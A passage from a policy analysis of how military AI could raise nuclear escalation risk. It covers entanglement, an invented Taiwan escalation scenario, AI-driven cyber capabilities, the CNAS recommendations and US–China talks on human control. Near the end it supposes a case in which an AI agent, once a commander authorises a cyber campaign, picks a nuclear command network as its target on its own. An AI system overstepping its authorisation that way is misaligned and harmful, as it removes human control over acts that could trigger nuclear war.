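Something like this may already be happening. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI cite the full CNAS report and link China's buildup to its worries about advanced American conventional weapons, which they expect to become more autonomous. They say these worries are probably one of several factors behind the buildup. They also expect large, varied arsenals to remain fairly secure, while the smaller forces of India, Pakistan and North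 Korea may become more vulnerable.

A government that can't afford more launchers might decide to fire its existing ones sooner. It could adopt launch on warning, which makes false alarms more dangerous, or let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. Winter-Levy adds that trucks that drive faster have more accidents, and that forces that cut their radio traffic to avoid interception are harder to control. So the measures that preserve deterrence can also make accidental war more likely. A commentary from LawAI likewise predicts that if very advanced AI threatens deterrence, states will take serious risks to keep their nuclear threats credible.

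### A war over Taiwan

Chernavskikh and Palayer give examples of entanglement, the overlap of conventional and nuclear systems. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional attacks, some American stealth bombers can carry nuclear weapons and also attack ships with conventional ones, and Russia's Iskander launcher fires missiles with either kind of warhead. China also has dual-use missiles. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) cites a 2024 study of them for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

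The table shows how this overlap could turn a conventional war over Taiwan into a nuclear one. The scenario is invented and isn't a forecast.

| Step | Would it happen without AI? | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. China attacks Taiwan, and US forces intervene | Yes | Little |
| 2. US forces hunt the mobile missiles that threaten their ships and bases | Yes | They find more launchers, and find them faster |
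| 3. Strikes hit missile units that also have nuclear warheads, and a cyberattack disables a radar or satellite that also warns of nuclear attack | Yes, because the systems already overlap | More of these hits occur in less time |
| 4. Beijing concludes that Washington is trying to disarm it | Perhaps | Fear that AI can find the remaining launchers makes this conclusion more likely |
| 5. China scatters its launchers, fits warheads to missiles and prepares to launch on warning | Yes, if step 4 has happened | A faster war leaves less time to check |
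| 6. Washington takes this for preparation to attack and considers striking first | Perhaps | Software may present a guess about China's intentions as a finding |
| 7. One side uses a nuclear weapon | Perhaps | Nothing, if people make the decision |

No step strictly requires AI, and the third happens only because the two countries built forces that serve both purposes. AI matters most at step 4. If Beijing thinks the remaining launchers are safe, it can treat the loss of 20 as a painful part of a conventional war. If it thinks American software will find the others by tomorrow, the same loss looks like the beginning of a disarming attack, even if the software can't actually find them. Chernavskikh and Palayer, again citing CNAS, similarly argue that AI is especially likely to worsen entanglement when it makes an attack seem more likely to succeed.

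Step 6 involves a different weakness because it requires inferring intentions. Chernavskikh and Palayer consider AI much less reliable at this than at predicting where a missile will land, which depends on physical laws. For example, a country that scatters its launchers may be protecting them or preparing to fire them.

The process could stop at several points. Most Chinese warheads are in storage, so step 5 would take time and give both governments a chance to talk. Beijing would also have to break its no-first-use pledge to fire first. Sources disagree about whether anyone could restrain China's leader. Chernavskikh and Palayer say that a launch may need the approval of a collective body, while Singer says that only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has that authority. Horowitz says that nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat, so a fast-moving war wouldn't necessarily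 push them into nuclear use. He makes an exception for mixed command systems.

The closest real test comes from Ukraine, which has used drones with AI to strike Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which is encouraging evidence that a country can lose parts of its nuclear forces to conventional weapons without escalating. However, Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine puts more emphasis on air attacks as grounds for nuclear use and explicitly mentions drones. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons and couldn't follow up with a disarming strike. The United States could, so Beijing would have more reason to fear that similar attacks were the start of one.

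### Evidence from cyberspace

The most direct evidence on the offense-defense balance comes from cyberspace, because attackers and defenders use AI there every day. In *Tipping the Scales*, a later CNAS study, Withers (2025) defines the balance by the resources each side needs to succeed and notes that it varies from one pair of opponents to another.

An advantage for defense isn't always good for nuclear stability. Better missile defense protects cities but can weaken a rival's ability to retaliate, while better defense of command networks preserves a country's own ability to retaliate. Analysts therefore have to apply the third factor in the CNAS framework to each AI task separately.

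Withers judges that AI had mostly helped cyber defenders up to 2025, because it can watch very large networks and respond at machine speed. Three trends could reverse this. The best AI has become expensive to run, so a defender may be unable to afford it for every system, while an attacker can concentrate on one. Attackers can also better tolerate unreliable tools, since a failed attack usually does them less harm than a failed defense does the defender. And AI may automate whole operations, from choosing a target to doing the damage. Today a sophisticated attack can take months to prepare, which helps explain why cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

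Of these, cost probably matters least for nuclear networks. US nuclear command consists of more than 150 systems, and the government would presumably pay to search them all thoroughly. Automation is more worrying because it could give a state a usable cyberattack within days of a crisis, which Withers warns could make military first strikes more attractive.

AI could also weaken the protection a network gets from being disconnected from the internet. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, worked inside a disconnected facility, but its makers needed years of intelligence on the exact equipment to program every move in advance. AI that could adapt to what it found would need much less of this preparation, though it would still have to get inside the network.

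These abilities have improved quickly. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Anthropic's Claude 4 models scored about 55 percent in May 2025, up from 20 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. In September 2025, Withers still called a fully autonomous hacker speculative. Seven months later, Anthropic described its Claude Mythos Preview model as a leap in hacking ability and for that reason limited it to selected organizations, to help them secure their software. Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them.

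Withers had suggested this kind of staged release to give defenders a head start. How much it helps depends on whether the strongest AI finds every flaw that weaker systems find. If it doesn't, a rival with weaker AI could still find a flaw the defender missed.

In December 2026, the concern spread from software to the mathematics of encryption when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum encryption, which rely on different mathematics. They plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

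Official warnings were harder to interpret. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. On the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the NSA also urged a faster move to the new standards for the most sensitive American networks.

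None of this shows that anyone can break into a nuclear network. The companies didn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether any nuclear command system uses them. Breaking encryption also wouldn't be enough to take control. An attacker might be able to read messages that reveal where launchers are, or forge a message, but would still need access to the communications, and a forged order would have to pass the other checks.

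The discovery weakens one reason for confidence. Winter-Levy expects nuclear networks to survive cyberattacks partly because states use several of them, with different software. Different software protects against a bug in one program, but not against a flaw in the underlying mathematics, which would affect every network that relied on the same algorithm.

The companies told the US government about the flaws before telling the public and kept their methods secret, which favored American defenders. Russian and Chinese planners have less reason to be reassured, because they know that Washington heard about the weaknesses first, and they may not know whether their own nuclear communications are exposed.

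## The eight recommendations and what has happened since

CNAS wants American policymakers to prepare for these dangers before the technologies are widely used. The summary gives each of its eight recommendations in one line, so most of the practical detail below comes from other sources. The table groups the recommendations by whose cooperation they need and matches each to the danger it would reduce.

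| Who has to cooperate | Recommendation | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else | Build expertise on AI and nuclear weapons, including how China and Russia approach them | Officials approve or reject systems they don't understand |
| Nobody else | Write policy and technical criteria for how and when humans stay in the loop | A person approves the machine's output without being able to check it |
| Nobody else | Include AI in oversight and reviews of the US arsenal | A shared fault goes unnoticed until a crisis |
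| Nobody else | Invest in AI-enabled cyber and space capabilities for defense and resilience | Satellites and networks that are tempting to attack |
| Allies | Consult on how AI will affect extended deterrence | Allies lose confidence in American protection |
| Other governments | Bring AI into nuclear diplomacy, and the reverse | Negotiators on one subject overlook the other |
| Other governments | Establish and promote norms for the safe use of AI around nuclear arsenals | Each country automates because it expects its rivals to |
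| China and Russia | Set up ways to reduce risk and manage crises | An accident looks like an attack |

Washington can start on the first four whenever it likes. The last three can fail even if it does everything right.

### What already existed in February 2025

Some of this work was under way before the report came out. According to CNAS (2024), the Pentagon promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review always to keep a human in the loop for nuclear use, and in November 2023 more than 40 countries, but not China or Russia, joined the United States in endorsing a political declaration on responsible military AI.

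On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covers only that decision, not the early warning, intelligence and target planning that shape it, or conventional and cyber attacks that might hit nuclear forces. It has no legal force, and Russia was not part of it. Within three weeks, Saltini and Pan (2024) argued in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* for going further. Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, who both served in the Biden White House, also treat the agreement as only a start in their interview for ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*.

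Congress added its own position in December 2024, in Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for 2025. The section makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's order to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. This means a person has to act for the launch to happen, so a system that proceeds unless somebody stops it would not qualify. The section also refers to checking that orders are genuine, so it applies to more of the command system than the Biden–Xi sentence does. But it is a statement of policy and sets no technical standard for systems to meet.

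The later events below can't be credited to CNAS on the available evidence, and several of them continue this earlier work.

### What Washington can do alone

One of the eight recommendations is to build expertise. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit in Washington, writes in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that people who build the most advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI. Shanahan, the retired general, points out in his Arms Control Association article that no current simulation captures the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, so officials need exercises and wargames as well as courses.

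Much of the visible work since the report has been outside government. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) held an expert roundtable in February 2025 and another a year later, which FAS (2026) wrote up with funding from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. NTI (2025) interviewed 32 experts and then proposed a national commission on nuclear security innovation.

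The recommendation on criteria is the most useful of the eight because it could turn a slogan into something engineers can test. CNAS asks for criteria on "all nuclear-related processes", which cover much more than the launch decision. Policy criteria might specify which actions need a person's approval and how much time that person must have, while technical criteria might specify how often the person must catch the machine's mistakes.

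Suppose the Pentagon required officers to reject at least 90 percent of false alarms. It could insert simulated false alarms into their shifts and count how many they caught. To be 95 percent confident that the officers met the standard, it would need them to catch 29 in a row, since officers who caught exactly 90 percent would get through 29 tests less than 5 percent of the time. For a 99 percent standard, it would need 299 in a row. A warning center that runs all year could manage that many tests, but it would be much harder for a president's advisers, who rarely rehearse. Officers who suspected a drill might also behave differently in a real emergency.

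There is little public sign of such criteria. FAS's *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) found no US government guidance that constrained AI in NC3. A separate FAS proposal, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, warns that people who defer to generative AI can go from making a decision to watching the machine make it. Regular tests might reveal this shift, though a written rule wouldn't prevent it.

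The most developed idea for reviewing the arsenal is the nuclear fail-safe review, a comprehensive, independent and periodic check for ways that accidents, mistakes or unauthorized people could lead to nuclear use. In September 2026, Williams called for "AI-informed" versions in every country with nuclear weapons. Reviewers could once assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central and that engineers can test the technology adequately. Williams doubts these assumptions still hold, especially as AI moves into intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations that are outside the nuclear system but inform nuclear decisions.

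A review of this kind would probably start with an inventory, because inspectors who examined two early-warning channels separately, for example, could miss that both relied on the same AI model. The inventory would also have to cover contractors and conventional forces, which nuclear reviewers may have no authority to inspect. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, wants military officials to report regularly on AI in nuclear operations and independent auditors to check their practices. Publishing everything would help an attacker find weak points, so the auditors would presumably report much of what they found in secret.

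The investment in cyber and space capabilities is meant to make attacks less worthwhile. An enemy has a strong reason to strike a satellite, even in a conventional war, if that one strike can blind the early-warning system. Spreading the job across, say, ten satellites, with software that quickly reroutes their data, means that destroying one achieves little. This is one area where the Pentagon does seem to be acting. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence and office work, but that work on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command continued.

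That low priority is partly good news, since it gives the military time to write rules first. But a review limited to "nuclear AI" would leave out the intelligence and planning tools that the Pentagon is adopting faster.

### What allies need to know

Extended deterrence is a promise to defend allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. It depends on both the ally and its enemy believing that the United States would risk nuclear war to keep that promise. If Japan came to think that AI would soon let China find American submarines, for example, it might doubt that Washington would take that risk. It might also worry that American AI would speed up strikes on Chinese missile units and draw retaliation onto bases in Japan.

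Consultation would mean telling allies where American planning uses AI, letting them test the arrangements in joint exercises and agreeing on what their own AI systems may contribute to a shared understanding of a crisis. Allies might object if they are told a system is safe but not shown how it works. Governments usually hold these talks in private, so outsiders can't easily judge how much progress they have made.

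Some allies are also looking beyond American protection. In March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its nuclear arsenal and adopt "forward deterrence" to strengthen the security of other European states, according to Perry World House. An American agreement with Beijing and Moscow on AI would therefore leave out a growing European nuclear force, although Macron's announcement wasn't about AI.

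### Diplomacy with China and Russia

Bringing AI into nuclear diplomacy depends partly on which officials attend the meetings. In China, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles both subjects, while Washington divides AI policy among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and others, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). When the two governments prepared to discuss AI in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. Preparing for AI talks through the Treasury falls short of the integration that CNAS recommended.

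The traditional nuclear forums are in poor shape. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, is reviewed roughly every five years, and the 2026 conference ended in May without consensus, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. New START is gone as well. Perry World House proposes using the momentum behind AI safety to make progress on nuclear risk, because governments may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear systems than on AI or nuclear risk more generally. That is plausible for promises about human control, which don't require anyone to give up a weapon, but less so for limits on AI used to find submarines or missile launchers.

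The most detailed suggestions since the report came from two participants in a US–China dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed red lines against AI that decides on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and also suggested a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

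These proposals would fill a gap in the Biden–Xi statement, which permits an autonomous cyberattack on a command network as long as a person decides whether to launch nuclear weapons in response. But neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that they reached no formal AI agreement, but the White House said the two countries would set up a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese account said AI must remain under human control. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes this as an echo of the 2024 statement. The new wording covers all AI, so it is broader but vaguer about nuclear weapons. The governments also agreed to speed up work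 on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

An incident channel could help in a scenario Jiang describes, where one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. A message that the operation was unauthorized, or that an investigation had begun, might delay retaliation.

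A crisis channel would help only if the other side answered. During the "spy balloon" crisis of February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take American calls. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. Automated cyber exchanges could be over in minutes. The recipient would also have to believe the message, since an attacker could use the same channel to claim that a deliberate operation was an accident. If both sides used the channel for small incidents, they would have a record by which to judge messages in a large one.

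It isn't clear that the channel will work this way. As of November 17, 2026, talks due that month had not taken place, and public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Two days later, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump's position rules out a global treaty for now but leaves room for arrangements between two governments.

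The leaders also agreed to draw up a plan for a "relationship of strategic stability", in the words of Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese government uses the phrase for the relationship as a whole, including trade and the fight against drugs, rather than for nuclear policy alone.

Russia has done much less with Washington on this subject. Moscow says humans will keep control of nuclear decisions, but no US–Russian counterpart to the Biden–Xi statement is publicly known. StratNews Global's account of the full CNAS report describes both Russia and China as hesitant about binding agreements on military AI. The most notable recent contact was on November 19, when Trump, Xi and Putin held the first three-way talks among the countries' leaders. They met for more than an hour and discussed nuclear arms and the war in Ukraine,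 according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026).

### Can anyone check?

Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes limits on AI in nuclear systems as hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but software that waits for human approval may run on the same computer as software that doesn't, and a government could switch the software after the inspector left. A thorough inspection of the code would also show a rival how to attack the command system.

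Lonergan replies that the 2026 arrangements shouldn't be rejected for lacking verification, because they aren't arms control. They are closer to confidence-building measures, the voluntary steps Washington and Moscow took during the Cold War to make their behavior easier for each other to understand. Such measures can reduce the chance of a mistake without limiting anyone's weapons.

Governments also have some incentive to comply. None wants its missiles to launch because of a software error, so leaders who promise to keep a person at the final step are mostly promising to do what they already prefer. But this means the promise is easiest to trust when it has little effect on what a government does. An unverified promise is much weaker where a government sees a military advantage in automation, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. Partial checks are possible because satellites and large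 radars are visible from outside. A rival could confirm that a country has two kinds of warning sensor, though not that they run on separate software.

Some people also doubt that diplomats can keep up with AI. Perry World House replies that militaries absorb technology slowly, so an agreement made now would stay relevant for years, and that commercial AI standards are partly public, so an agreement could easily refer to them. The first argument is reasonable for command systems that take a decade to replace, but less reassuring for cyberattacks, where AI's abilities have changed substantially within months.

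### What counts as human control?

Governments that sign the same commitment to human control could disagree in good faith about whether they are keeping it. SIPRI finds no shared understanding of "human in the loop", "human on the loop", "human control" or "meaningful human control", and little clarity about where individual countries stand. One government might think it has human control if an officer can cancel an automatic action within 30 seconds, while another might require the officer to approve the action first.

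Vague wording may have made the 2024 statement easier to reach, and an attempt to define every term could stall. A list of prohibited actions might be more practical. Sisson's rule on cyberattacks, for example, requires agreement on who starts an attack but not on what control means in general. It still leaves hard cases, such as when a commander authorizes a cyber campaign and an AI agent later chooses a nuclear command network as its target. But two delegations could discuss that case and either settle it or learn that they disagree.

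The American criteria would help here too. Washington can't explain to Beijing what it means by human control until it has decided for itself.

### When defense looks like preparation for attack

One problem with the recommendation to invest in cyber and space capabilities is that defensive innovations can make other countries feel less secure. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* raises this possibility in its discussion of arms races. AI that finds flaws in American networks can also find them in Chinese networks. A large group of satellites that keeps working after an attack is good for early warning, but if the satellites carry radar, they can also track mobile missile launchers.

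So the effect on rivals depends on how the money is spent. Repairing software, adding separate communication routes and putting nuclear and conventional warning on different satellites all protect American forces without doing much to expose anyone else's. Better sensors for tracking launchers do more to expose rival forces than to protect American ones. CNAS ties the investment to defense, resilience and fewer incentives to attack, which suggests protective projects, but a rival will judge the equipment by what it can do. Washington might explain some of these programs through the new dialogue with Beijing, although it would be reluctant to describe the most sensitive ones.

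### Was the report too pessimistic about diplomacy?

CNAS warned that strained US relations with China and Russia, and closer coordination between the two, would make progress difficult. Relations with Russia are plainly strained, but China is a more mixed case. It agreed to the 2024 statement during a period of intense rivalry and to an AI incident channel in 2026, both times without Russia. Coordination with Russia may limit what China will accept, but it hasn't prevented these modest steps.

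Both steps also required little of China, which did not have to slow its buildup, reveal how its warning system works or change a weapon. Coordination with Russia might matter more if Washington asked for a larger concession, because China would have to consider whether making it would weaken a partner.

Some of the obstacles are in Washington. Kimball wrote in September 2026 that the Trump administration had promised a new era of multilateral arms control after New START expired but had failed to engage constructively with China or Russia. The three countries' leaders did discuss nuclear arms when they met in November, which partly answers that criticism. Four of the recommendations need no foreign consent, and progress on those is a better measure of how serious the United States is. Strained relations with China do not justify leaving the criteria unwritten.
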